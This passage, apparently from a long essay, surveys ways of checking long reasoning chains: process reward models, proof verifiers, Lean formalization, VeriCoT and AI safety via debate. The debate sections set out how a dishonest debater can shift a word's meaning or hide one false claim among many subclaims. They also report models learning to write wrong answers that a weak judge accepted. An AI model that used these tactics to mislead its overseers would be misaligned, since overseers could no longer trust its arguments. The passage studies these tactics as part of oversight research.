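After training, w was low for early steps and high for late ones, so the model relied on whichever pass had processed more of the chain by that step.

An ordinary PRM has the whole chain as input when it scores the last step, so it could detect a missing case at that point, but it can't then lower the score of an earlier step. BiPRM can lower earlier scores, although neither of its passes has processed the whole chain when it scores a step in the middle.

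Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three small models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. When the 1.5-billion-parameter model picked the best of 8 to 128 candidate solutions, average accuracy rose from 47.4% to 51.3%. Its average score on *ProcessBench*, where the task is to find the first error, rose from 24.6 to 30.2 out of 100. The paper's headline figure for error detection is an average relative gain of 37.7%, which is higher than these averages suggest because some scores started very low, such as one that rose from 13.3 to 32.9. The second pass doubles the computation, but that doesn't explain the gain, because BiPRM also beat a pair of forward-only models with averaged scores in all twelve comparisons, by margins from under half a point to six points.

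It is less clear that BiPRM gains by finding faults that only later steps reveal. In the main example Zhang and colleagues give, a sequence begins 1, 3, 7, 15. The chain includes a conjecture that the nth term is 2n − 1 (it is actually 2ⁿ − 1), followed by a supposed proof that uses incorrect algebra. The forward pass gave the conjecture a score of 1.00 and the reverse pass gave it 0.29. But the conjecture makes the third term 5, and an earlier step had already calculated it as 7, so a better forward PRM could have rejected the conjecture without seeing the later steps.

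The reverse pass also reads the final answer first, so some of its advantage may come from detecting an answer that looks wrong. It can also miss errors that the forward pass catches. In another example, a chain drops a factor of 2 while working out the radius of a circle. The reverse pass gave that step 0.63, apparently because the later steps follow smoothly, while the forward pass gave it 0.01.

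### Steps that the writer later takes back

Reasoning models often generate a lot of text before they answer, and much of it is trial and error, with approaches started and then abandoned because of a mistake. This is probably the best practical argument for reading the whole chain, because a process reward model (PRM) that scores step 10 as soon as it appears can't take into account a correction made at step 30.

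*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) instructs its verifier, the Outcome-based Process Verifier, to count a step that looks wrong as correct if a later step soundly revises it. If there are several revisions, only the last one matters. A solution that tries several approaches passes if its conclusions are right and at least one approach is sound.

These instructions do not distinguish whether a step was right from whether the final argument still depends on it. Suppose a model writes 17 × 6 = 112 at line 10 and corrects this to 102 at line 30. Line 10 is still wrong, but the argument no longer depends on it. If the model uses 112 again at line 50, the argument depends on the error again, and a verifier that has stopped counting line 10 as an error may miss this. A record of premises could handle this by treating the correction at line 30 like the end of a case, after which no step may use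 line 10. Keeping that record up to date would require reading the chain, but the check of each step could stay small.

OPV's verifier seldom receives abandoned steps, because another model, DeepSeek-V3, first rewrites the reasoning as a short solution, usually of 5 to 15 steps. This version keeps the calculations and case analyses and leaves out most of the false starts. The verifier then reads the whole solution and identifies the first wrong step, if there is one.

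Wu and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to do this, using more than 40,000 solutions labelled by experts. Three experts judged each of the roughly 2,200 solutions in the test set, and a solution counted as flawed only if at least two of them found an error within the same two-step window. Wu and colleagues allowed this leeway because some errors span several steps and are hard to assign to one, which directly supports the view that not every fault has a single location.

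Without a reference answer, OPV correctly classified 83.1% of the test solutions as sound or flawed. The model it started from scored 69.4%, and the much larger Qwen3-Max-Preview scored 75.2%. OPV's accuracy was 71.9% when it also had to identify the exact faulty step in flawed solutions. On *ProcessBench*, though, it was no better than the best of the larger models. OPV also helped choose between answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solved about 55% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition. A plain majority vote over 64 attempts raised this to 66.6%, and weighting the votes by OPV's verdicts raised it to 73.3%.

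All the models in the main test read solutions that DeepSeek-V3 had already shortened, so OPV's lead comes from its training and is little evidence of the value of shortening. Shortening also has risks. When Wu and colleagues ran OPV on 674,000 AI-written solutions, it flagged about 8% of them. Experts reviewed 50 of the flagged solutions and found 6 false alarms, 2 of which arose because the summary had left gaps in sound reasoning. The original model wrote these summaries, not DeepSeek-V3. It would be worse if a summary hid a broken step, because the verifier would then pass an argument that the original model never made. This matters much more to someone who wants to oversee how the model reasoned than to someone who only wants a correct proof.

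### Omissions are hard to see even with the whole text

Someone who reads the whole argument at least has a chance of noticing an omission, such as a missing case. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people and models notice omissions, though in moral reasoning about pictures and not in mathematics. Each of 800 participants saw an image, a short scenario and a model's step-by-step explanation of whether the behaviour was acceptable, then said whether the reasoning contained an error. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important premise or step, added a contradiction, or invented a detail.

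They reported an error in 39.4% of the explanations with an omission, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so they were worse at spotting omissions than the 39.4% suggests. Six vision-language models, which read images as well as text, also caught omissions less often than contradictions. Depending on the model, they caught 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions.

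The wording of the question made a large difference:

| Prompt to the model | Omissions caught | False alarms on sound explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Generic question about errors | 31% | 20% |
| List of error types to look for | 79% | 20% |
| Question aimed at omissions | 90% | 50% |

A model that flagged 20% of explanations at random would catch 20% of omissions, so the generic prompt was only 11 points better than chance. With the list of error types, the margin was 59 points. With the question aimed at omissions, the model caught more of them, but it also raised so many false alarms that the margin fell to 40 points.

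These results give mixed support to whole-argument checks. Every reader had the complete explanation, but the human readers still missed most omissions. The models did better when told to look for particular kinds of fault, which is similar to the earlier proposal to make case coverage a separate step. It is uncertain how far this applies to proofs, because a premise missing from a moral explanation may be too obvious to mention, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, whereas a missing case in a proof is a definite gap.

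### One verdict for a whole proof

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two ways of judging on competition proofs. In whole-proof judging, the open model GPT-OSS-120B gave one verdict on the entire proof. In step-based judging, it divided the proof into steps and judged each in turn, and the proof passed only if every step did. The table also shows the result for the same model with a stricter whole-proof prompt, which required a rigorous justification of every step.

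| Method | Accepted proofs that were sound | Sound proofs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 73.6% | 78.5% |
| Step by step | 89.4% | 36.4% |
| Whole proof, strict prompt | 95.0% | 26.2% |

Whole-proof judging had higher overall accuracy than step-based judging, 89.1% against 85.1%, and Mahdavi and colleagues conclude that it works best. But the better choice depends on whether it is worse to accept a flawed proof or to reject a sound one. The published rates imply that about 94 of the 429 proofs were sound. Whole-proof judging then accepted about 74 of these along with 26 flawed proofs, while step-based judging accepted about 34 sound proofs and only 4 flawed ones. Someone who must avoid accepting a flawed proof would prefer the step-based method.

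The step-based method probably rejected so many sound proofs because it required every step to pass. If a verifier is right about each good step 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, a sound ten-step proof has a 35% chance of passing. The strict prompt involved a similar tradeoff without dividing the proof into steps. The comparison may therefore be better evidence about strictness than about how much a verifier should read. It also doesn't test giving a verifier only selected premises, because the step-based judge saw each step highlighted within the proof.

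A single verdict on a whole proof can also be right for bad reasons. Mahdavi and colleagues tested a crude rule on another set of proofs. It rejected a proof if the problem contained the word "triangle", accepted any other proof that contained three hyphens in a row, and rejected the rest. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It worked because the models that wrote the proofs were bad at geometry, and the stronger ones often separated sections with hyphens. A verifier that has to identify the wrong step can't rely on such cues as easily.

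Stronger models make fewer mistakes when they judge whole proofs, but on hard problems even a low error rate can be too high. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs by GPT-OSS of two difficult problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 were seriously flawed, but GPT-5 accepted 7 of them, so anyone using it to find a correct proof would have ended up with only wrong ones. Its accuracy was 85.4%, although the paper gives 87.2%. Supplying a correct solution for comparison didn't solve the problem, and neither did taking a majority of five verdicts. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

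## The view that the context should be carried by a proof assistant

With a proof assistant, a program works out what is still in force at step 40. Selecting premises and reading the whole argument both leave that work to a person or a model. The writer puts the argument into a formal language, and the program tracks the assumptions, looks up the definitions and checks every inference. The main example is Lean, whose community library, Mathlib, supplies the definitions and theorems that most Lean proofs start from.

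### How Lean stores assumptions

At each point in an unfinished proof, Lean prints a list of everything the writer may use, then the symbol ⊢, then the goal, which is the statement still to prove. The list is the Γ of the earlier notation, but Lean assembles it automatically. For example, one goal on the AI formalization leaderboard that Lean's developers publish is to identify a finite group G. The list includes the facts that G is finite and simple and that two of its elements don't commute.

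Here is the x² = 3x chain in Lean, with its wrong conclusion:

```
example (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 = 3 * x) : x = 3 := by
  have case1 : x ≠ 0 → x = 3 := by
    intro hx
    have h3 : x = 3 := mul_left_cancel₀ hx (by linear_combination h)
    exact h3
  exact h3
```

The first line states the claim that if x is a real number and x² = 3x, then x = 3. The third line assumes x ≠ 0 and names this assumption hx. The fourth cancels x from both sides, which Lean allows only because hx shows that x isn't 0, and names the result h3. The case ends with the fifth line. The last line tries to use h3 again, and Lean rejects it as an unknown name. All that remains at that point is this:

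```
x : ℝ
h : x ^ 2 = 3 * x
case1 : x ≠ 0 → x = 3
⊢ x = 3
```

The remaining result, case1, is "if x ≠ 0, then x = 3", the same as line 4 of the dependency-numbered version on paper. If the writer tries to use case1 instead of h3, Lean requires a proof that x ≠ 0, and there isn't one.

This works because Lean treats a proof of "if x ≠ 0, then x = 3" as a function that takes a proof that x ≠ 0 and returns a proof that x = 3. The name hx refers to the input, so neither hx nor anything built from it inside the function has meaning outside it. Commands such as `linear_combination` construct pieces of the proof automatically and may contain bugs, but a small program called the kernel checks each inference in the finished proof.

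Lean also blocks several of the other distant errors. Mathlib has separate names for the two meanings of "increasing". `Monotone` allows equal values and `StrictMono` doesn't, so a writer who has assumed `Monotone` can't use a theorem that requires `StrictMono`. If a writer introduces k twice, Lean treats the two as different variables, so 2k + 2k doesn't become 4k by accident. Lean would also expose the missing case in the bad proof that n² + n is always divisible by 3. Splitting n by its remainder would produce three goals, and the omitted one would stay open.

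A drawback of fixed definitions is that an early choice constrains everything after it. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a practitioner reports that the worst frustrations with Lean seldom came from proving single theorems. More often, an earlier decision turned out to block progress, and in one case the fix was to rewrite several definitions and proofs.

### Contexts in Automath

The idea goes back to Automath, a formal language that the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn began developing in 1967. Each line of an Automath text belongs to a context, an ordered list of variables and assumptions. An assumption is treated as a variable that stands for a proof of it. To use a line outside its context, the writer has to supply a value for each variable and a proof of each assumption, so a result proved under x ≠ 0 can't be used elsewhere without a proof that x ≠ 0. Lean follows the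 same principle. In the 1970s, L. S. van Benthem Jutting used Automath to check the whole of Edmund Landau's textbook on the foundations of the number system.

De Bruijn also proposed a Mathematical Vernacular, an intermediate language with a formal grammar that would keep the natural "resting points" of a human argument. Sun's prose verifier borrows this idea but relies on a language model to keep the records, and no program checks that the model has listed the right context. Sun thinks that trying to write out the details is enough to expose many hidden errors. That may be true, but without a program to check the context, the verifier lacks the guarantee that makes a proof assistant attractive.

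### Translating ordinary text into logic

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, apply part of the method to reasoning that a language model writes in plain English. Their system, VeriCoT, keeps a growing list of established statements in logical notation and takes the steps in order:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If it can't, VeriCoT marks the step untranslatable.
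2. A program called Z3, which tests whether formulas can all be true together, compares the new formula with the list. If they conflict, VeriCoT marks a contradiction.
3. If the list already implies the formula, the step passes and joins the list.
4. Otherwise, the model looks for extra premises in the question, the source document or common sense. If they fit with the list and make the step follow, they join the list along with the step. If not, VeriCoT marks the step ungrounded.

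In their example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob, and the question is whether he qualifies for a benefit in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth year alone. The model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year, and then the step passes. Attaching earlier steps couldn't have supplied this premise, because the chain never stated it.

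Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on three datasets, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the language work. ProofWriter has small sets of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA, a part of LegalBench, has questions about tax law. The last column below follows from their published rates.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed |
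|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

On ProofWriter, where the rules are explicit, passing is a strong sign that the answer is right, but on BioASQ it raises the likelihood of a right answer by only about four percentage points. Final answers are an imperfect test of VeriCoT, which is meant to judge steps, because a chain can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and failing it may then be correct. Still, most chains fail, and outside ProofWriter about four in five of those have the right answer, so failure alone is little reason to distrust the answer. Without the search for extra premises, only 3.3% of chains passed on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA.

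When Feng and colleagues showed the model its errors and let it revise, the pass rates rose to 60%, 33% and 25%. The share of correct answers hardly changed, and on ProofWriter it fell slightly, from 75.8% to 74.1%, so the revisions seem mainly to have made the chains easier to verify. Training on chains that had passed improved accuracy somewhat more. A small model trained on them scored 51.1% on ProofWriter, compared with 47.3% for one trained on randomly chosen chains.

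VeriCoT's published algorithm never removes a statement from its list, so it can't drop an assumption when a case ends, which is the feature of Lean that matters most for the x² = 3x chain. "Suppose x ≠ 0" doesn't follow from anything earlier. VeriCoT would either mark it ungrounded, which is a false alarm, or accept it permanently and wrongly pass line 8. Translating line 3 as "if x ≠ 0, then x = 3" would avoid this, but then the model doing the translation has to keep track of the case.

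### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the writer intended. Suppose a translator adds the assumption x ≠ 0 to the first line of the Lean example. Lean will then accept a proof that x = 3. Every inference is valid, but the theorem has an assumption that the problem doesn't, which is the same error as at line 8. Only someone who compares the formal statement with the original problem will notice it.

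Definitions can cause the same trouble less visibly. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing a real number by zero gives zero. A translator who forgets this can state and prove something true that isn't the intended theorem. To catch the mistake, a reader has to look up a definition that may be in another file, so checking the translation still depends on distant context.

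The Charlie example has a small mismatch of this kind. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction if the step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15". Their own formulas don't produce a contradiction, because an age of 15 is both at most 15 and at most 18. Someone born in 2005 was 17 or 18 in 2023, but the formal premise contains only the upper limit. The step should still fail as ungrounded, so the mismatch does little harm here.

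How much a reader has to compare depends on the purpose. A reader who only wants to know whether the final theorem is true needs to compare only its statement and the definitions behind it. The lemmas along the way don't have to say what their author intended, because a lemma that has been proved is true either way. This can save a lot of reading. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes ten results that a model found and then formalized in Lean, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader has twelve statements to compare instead of 249 pages.

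If the purpose is to judge the reasoning a model wrote, the translation of every step matters. A formal proof may fill a gap that the prose left open or bypass a wrong step, so its success doesn't show that the original steps were sound. It is therefore much better evidence that the theorem is true than that each written step is correct, which is what the labels used in process supervision need to record.

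Failure in Lean is also ambiguous. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Formal Papers project used AI to formalize 27,939 papers. DeepMind warns that a discrepancy between a paper and its formal version may come from an unstated convention or a translation mistake rather than an error in the paper. Some of the proofs take known theorems as extra axioms because the library has no formal proof of them yet. The project's site, *Formal Papers*, states that people still need to verify whether the formal statements are faithful.

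It is harder to say how often translations go wrong. In VeriCoT's tests, a language model judged 87% to 96% of the premises drawn from source texts to be grounded in them, and 84% to 93% of the common-sense premises to be acceptable. These figures measure the quality of the premises, not whether the formulas match the English, and the model's judgments may be wrong.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives more direct evidence, though only as individual cases. Claude agents wrote formal statements, and other agents usually checked that each was true as written before anyone tried to prove it. These checks caught several false statements early. On the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma after arguing through a case that it should have computed. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. A false lemma wastes time but can't damage the final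 theorem, because it can't be proved. The dangerous error is a final statement that is provable but means the wrong thing, and the false lemmas don't show how common that is.

### What Lean covered in three results of 2026

Sun objects that AI agents cannot formalize advanced mathematics because proof assistants depend on libraries that people build and maintain. Work in the second half of 2026 has considerably weakened that objection.

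Fermat's Last Theorem states that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. In August 2026, Claude agents formalized a proof in about eleven days, following the argument that Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed in the 1990s. The formal proof has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, and it assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that the work took about six billion tokens of model output and that a program confirmed that the theorem's statement matches Mathlib's. There is little risk of mistranslating the theorem into Lean because its statement is one elementary line.

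DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) reports that early attempts failed because agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. The solution was a platform that stored the dependencies and checked each theorem separately, taking the statements that theorem relied on as given. This is a premise-restricted check on a very large scale. Such checks could all pass even if theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, so the final recheck had to recompile the whole collection and confirm that no theorem depended on itself.

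For matrix multiplication, the formal statement differs slightly from the published one. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, meaning that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 operations. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) compares the two versions. The Lean theorem covers every field (a number system with the usual arithmetic), but only programs that add, subtract and multiply. Unlike the Lean proof, OpenAI's paper also allows division and gives a minimum count for each matrix size, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that leaving out division doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields, so the difference is minor, but a reader has to know that theorem to see why.

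*GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside rebuild of the Lean proof, which has 592 files and 257,771 lines. Two independent checkers accepted the proof. The group also found that one consequence, about ordinary logic circuits, depended on a translation that OpenAI had given only in prose, and the group formalized that translation.

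In December 2026, Google DeepMind released an AI-generated proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The case concerns class groups, which measure how far unique factorisation fails in a number system. The conjecture predicts that one part of the class group, the 5-torsion, has an average size of exactly 2 for number systems built from the square root of a negative number. The first of two papers sets out a proof of this, and the second sets out a proof that a related quantity, the second moment for 3-torsion, is bounded. *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports DeepMind's statement that it formalized the main theorems of both papers in Lean without extra axioms. *DeepMind Says Gemini 4 Agents Proved a 42-Year-Old Maths Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the papers run to 261 pages and that the Lean code was still unpublished on 5 December.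 Until the code is published, outside readers can't compare the formal statements with the printed ones.

Formalizing proofs has become much faster. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, reports that OpenAI verified a 166-page proof in Lean in 17 hours. Cook estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, using a rule of thumb of 40 hours per textbook page and assuming that research is 20 times harder. The factor of 20 is a guess, but even without it the total would be 6,640 hours. Formal checking is also cheap enough to use while searching for a proof. Chaudhuri (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, reports that an agent resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem.

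Lean can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a fault, since fixed, that affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. This is a good reason to run a second, independently written checker, as Anthropic and Go Check Yourself both did.

### Reasoning that Lean can't settle

A proof assistant can take "this drug lowers blood pressure" as an assumption and track everything that depends on it, but it can't check whether the drug works, so a proof that uses the assumption will pass even if the assumption is false. The same limit applies to the practical uses that Cook suggests, such as verifying that a set of security policies is consistent and, given certain assumptions, achieves its purpose.

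Legal arguments often depend on whether a word applies. Suppose Charlie is away at university for most of the year. The whole dispute may be about whether he still "lives with" his parent, Bob, and a translator who writes `LivesWith(charlie, bob)` has settled it before the check begins. Lean would help check what follows from each reading, and it would stop a writer from switching readings halfway through.

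A plan, such as "first show that the sequence is bounded", is neither true nor false, so the kernel can't check it. In the failed convergence proof, Lean would accept all thirty lines about boundedness and leave the goal of convergence open. The writer would know that the proof was unfinished, but would still have to realise that boundedness can't finish it.

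## The view that an opponent should point to the broken commitment

Debate is a way of checking arguments written in ordinary language, including ones that a proof assistant can't settle, without asking the judge to keep track of everything. One AI model defends an argument, and an equally capable model tries to show that the argument is wrong. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training models this way in *AI safety via debate*. The two models take turns making short statements, and then a human decides which gave the most true and useful information.

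This view is appealing for distant errors because finding a conflict takes much more reading than confirming it. In the x² = 3x chain, line 8 takes "x = 3" from the case in lines 2 to 4, which has already closed. An opponent could quote these four lines together, and the judge would only have to read them and decide whether x could still be 0. Four hundred more lines between lines 4 and 8 would add to the opponent's reading but not to the judge's.

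The opponent still has to read the whole chain, as a premise selector does. But a premise selector only lists what a step seems to use, while the opponent is trained to find the line that makes the argument fail. The opponent can also expose a missing case by giving an example of it. If it invents a conflict, the judge can check the quoted lines and reject the objection.

### Questioning a copy that hasn't seen the later exchange

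A dishonest debater can escape this kind of challenge by changing what a word means. Suppose a debater has built a complicated function f that is flat over one short stretch, and wants to convince the judge that f never takes the same value twice. It claims that f is increasing and that an increasing function never takes the same value twice. Each claim is true under a different one of the two common definitions of "increasing".

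| Meaning of "increasing", for a < b | "f is increasing" | "An increasing function never repeats a value" |
|---|---|---|
| f(a) ≤ f(b) | true | false |
| f(a) < f(b) | false | true |

The debater says the word meant ≤ if the opponent disputes the first claim, and < if the opponent disputes the second. The opponent could explain this trick in a sentence or two, but a similar trick is much harder to explain when the word takes pages to define and the judge will read only a few hundred words.

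*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a remedy called cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater, and the opponent may later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of the later dispute, so it can't choose whichever meaning is convenient. If it answers that an increasing function may have f(a) = f(b), the opponent disputes the second claim, and if it answers the opposite, the opponent disputes the first. If the copy and the debater disagree, the opponent can quote both answers to the judge.

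Copying a language model only requires running it again with the later messages removed. People are harder to copy, so for human debaters Barnes and Christiano suggest bringing in a teammate who has read the debate only up to the disputed statement. This also gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes about what they mean.

The same method should work on a finished reasoning chain. One could cut the chain just after the line where a word first appears and ask the model that wrote it what the word means there. A model that hadn't settled on a meaning might give different answers on different runs, which would also be useful to know.

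### One disputed entry in a long computation

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to argue that debate could let a judge with limited time settle extremely long calculations. Their result assumed perfect play by debaters with unlimited computing power, and so did an extension that added cross-examination. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, removed that assumption. In their protocols, the honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited power, and the judge needs far less. The simplest version has three steps:

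1. Debater A writes out the whole computation as a numbered list of entries.
2. Debater B names one entry that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that the computation reads to produce it.
3. The judge reads only those entries. If the disputed one follows from the others, A wins, and otherwise B wins.

Suppose entry 12 records a price of 7, entry 899,998 records a quantity of 6, and entry 900,000 multiplies them and records 48. B names all three entries, and the judge sees that 6 × 7 isn't 48. The 899,988 entries between the price and the error make almost no difference, because the judge can look up the price by its address. An address takes about 20 binary digits in a list of a million entries, compared with 10 in a list of a thousand.

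If the final result is wrong, at least one entry must be wrong given the entries it depends on. An honest B will name such an entry, so the judge doesn't have to ask whether the price was right. This is a premise-restricted check in which the opponent chooses both the step and the premises.

In a computation, the program determines which entries a step reads, but in prose people can disagree about which earlier lines a step depends on. A hostile opponent could quote the definition of "increasing" from line 3 and leave out line 20, where the writer openly replaced it. The writer therefore needs a chance to reply by quoting line 20, and the judge then compares three lines instead of two.

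Some steps depend on human judgement, such as whether a study in a literature review has a clear methodological flaw. For these steps, A estimates the probability that a person would say yes. If B objects, human raters answer that one question, and A wins if its estimate was close enough. Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long argument, so the theorem requires that if every judgement's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount.

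The number of human judgements grows with K², so the method saves work only if K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps. For an argument of 10,000 steps, K would have to be well below 100, but in the worst case it is roughly 10,000. Even with K = 1, the published protocol has the judge sample the disputed judgement about 20 million times, so this version is only a proof of principle.

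Brown-Cohen and colleagues wanted competing debaters because several well-known theorems about checking a single untrusted prover fail when a computation can consult a black box, such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops protocols that handle such computations with only one prover and no opponent.

A more basic limitation is that A has to write out the full argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own working is short. A could instead write only a summary and expand whichever part the opponent disputes, but this creates a new problem.

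### When neither side can find the faulty step

Barnes and Christiano ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was false. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody knows a practical way to find its factors. A dishonest debater can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could repeatedly pick a range that contains a factor could factor the number.

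They also give a general recipe for defending a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that neither side can settle and that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and neither side knows which. The debater can split any claim X in the same way, using a new uncertain statement B, into "if B, then X" and "if (if B, then X), then X". After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 claims, and exactly one is false. An opponent who must choose a half to dispute in each round has to guess every time, and reaches the false claim with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

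The judge can't reject every long argument that the opponent calls suspicious, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound one. Suppose a sound argument has 1,024 steps, and the opponent claims that each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. If those chances were real and independent, the argument would contain at least one error with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. Checking 20 random steps wouldn't do much to help the judge tell this argument from one of the same length with a single flawed step, because the check would miss the flaw 98% of the time.

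Barnes and Christiano concede that the RSA argument looks odd enough for a judge to distrust it. But honest arguments in their physics debates could also be long and fragile. Two that they mapped had around 30 claims each before half of the argument was expanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to side with the honest debater.

This is less of a threat to a reasoning chain of forty or four hundred steps that is already written out, because the opponent can examine every step. But then it is unclear what the debate adds. Barnes and Christiano note that with enough computation to check every step, both debaters could write out their proofs in full and a model could look for flaws in them. I think the best reason to still use debate is that the overseer may not trust the model capable enough to do the checking.

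 Debate lets that model look for the flaw, and leaves the ruling to a weaker judge that the overseer does trust.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reply to the problem by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. The opponent, now called the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. A debate goes as follows:

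1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other. The prover gains if these imply a different probability for the original claim, in the direction it predicted, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
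4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats with that as the new claim.
5. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's new probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the whole argument no chance of holding. If the prover picks a subclaim at random, claims that 90% is too low and sends it to the human judge, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw from both sides doesn't help it.

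However, a dishonest estimator can spread small doubts over a sound argument, so the protocol needs a stability condition. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, no matter how the errors are related.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. That conclusion fails once a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If that quarter is chosen at random, each favourable study has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A proof that needs all of its 40 steps fails if a single step is wrong. If that step is chosen at random, each step has a 1/40 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 40.

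Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can earn a guaranteed reward if its argument is stable and it knows the answers to its subclaims. They also prove that for any dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward lower than that without using much more computation. Only the first result requires stability. Without it, the protocol may reject a sound argument, but an honest estimator can still defeat an unsound one.

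The paper gives mathematical proofs as its example of arguments that may fail the condition. Splitting a 1,024-step proof in half ten times doesn't avoid the difficulty. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but these multiply, so training would need on the order of 2¹⁰ debates, about one for each step, to get a useful signal. The paper suggests using Lean for mathematical subclaims and debate for subclaims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

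The guarantee is also limited to average rewards and doesn't cover the verdict in every debate. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but its method of constructing one needs the correct answers and can't be run in practice, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision corrects this by limiting changes in each subclaim's overall probability instead.

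### What happens when models debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) in prover-estimator debate about passages of several thousand words. The training failed. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and in a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, but results from models this weak are poor evidence for that. The passages were long, but the debates were shallow and had no deliberately hidden flaws, so the experiment didn't test obfuscation.

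A simpler form of debate has done better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. When the judge read only the solutions, the model learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic that argued against each solution largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. With the critic, accuracy also held up as training continued.

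The critic needed a limit of at most 150 words. Without one, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was wrong. A short limit suits an opponent that only has to quote two conflicting lines, although Kenton and colleagues warn that it can keep a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. Their judge read the whole solution and ruled on the final answer, so it is unclear how well a judge would do if it saw only the disputed lines.

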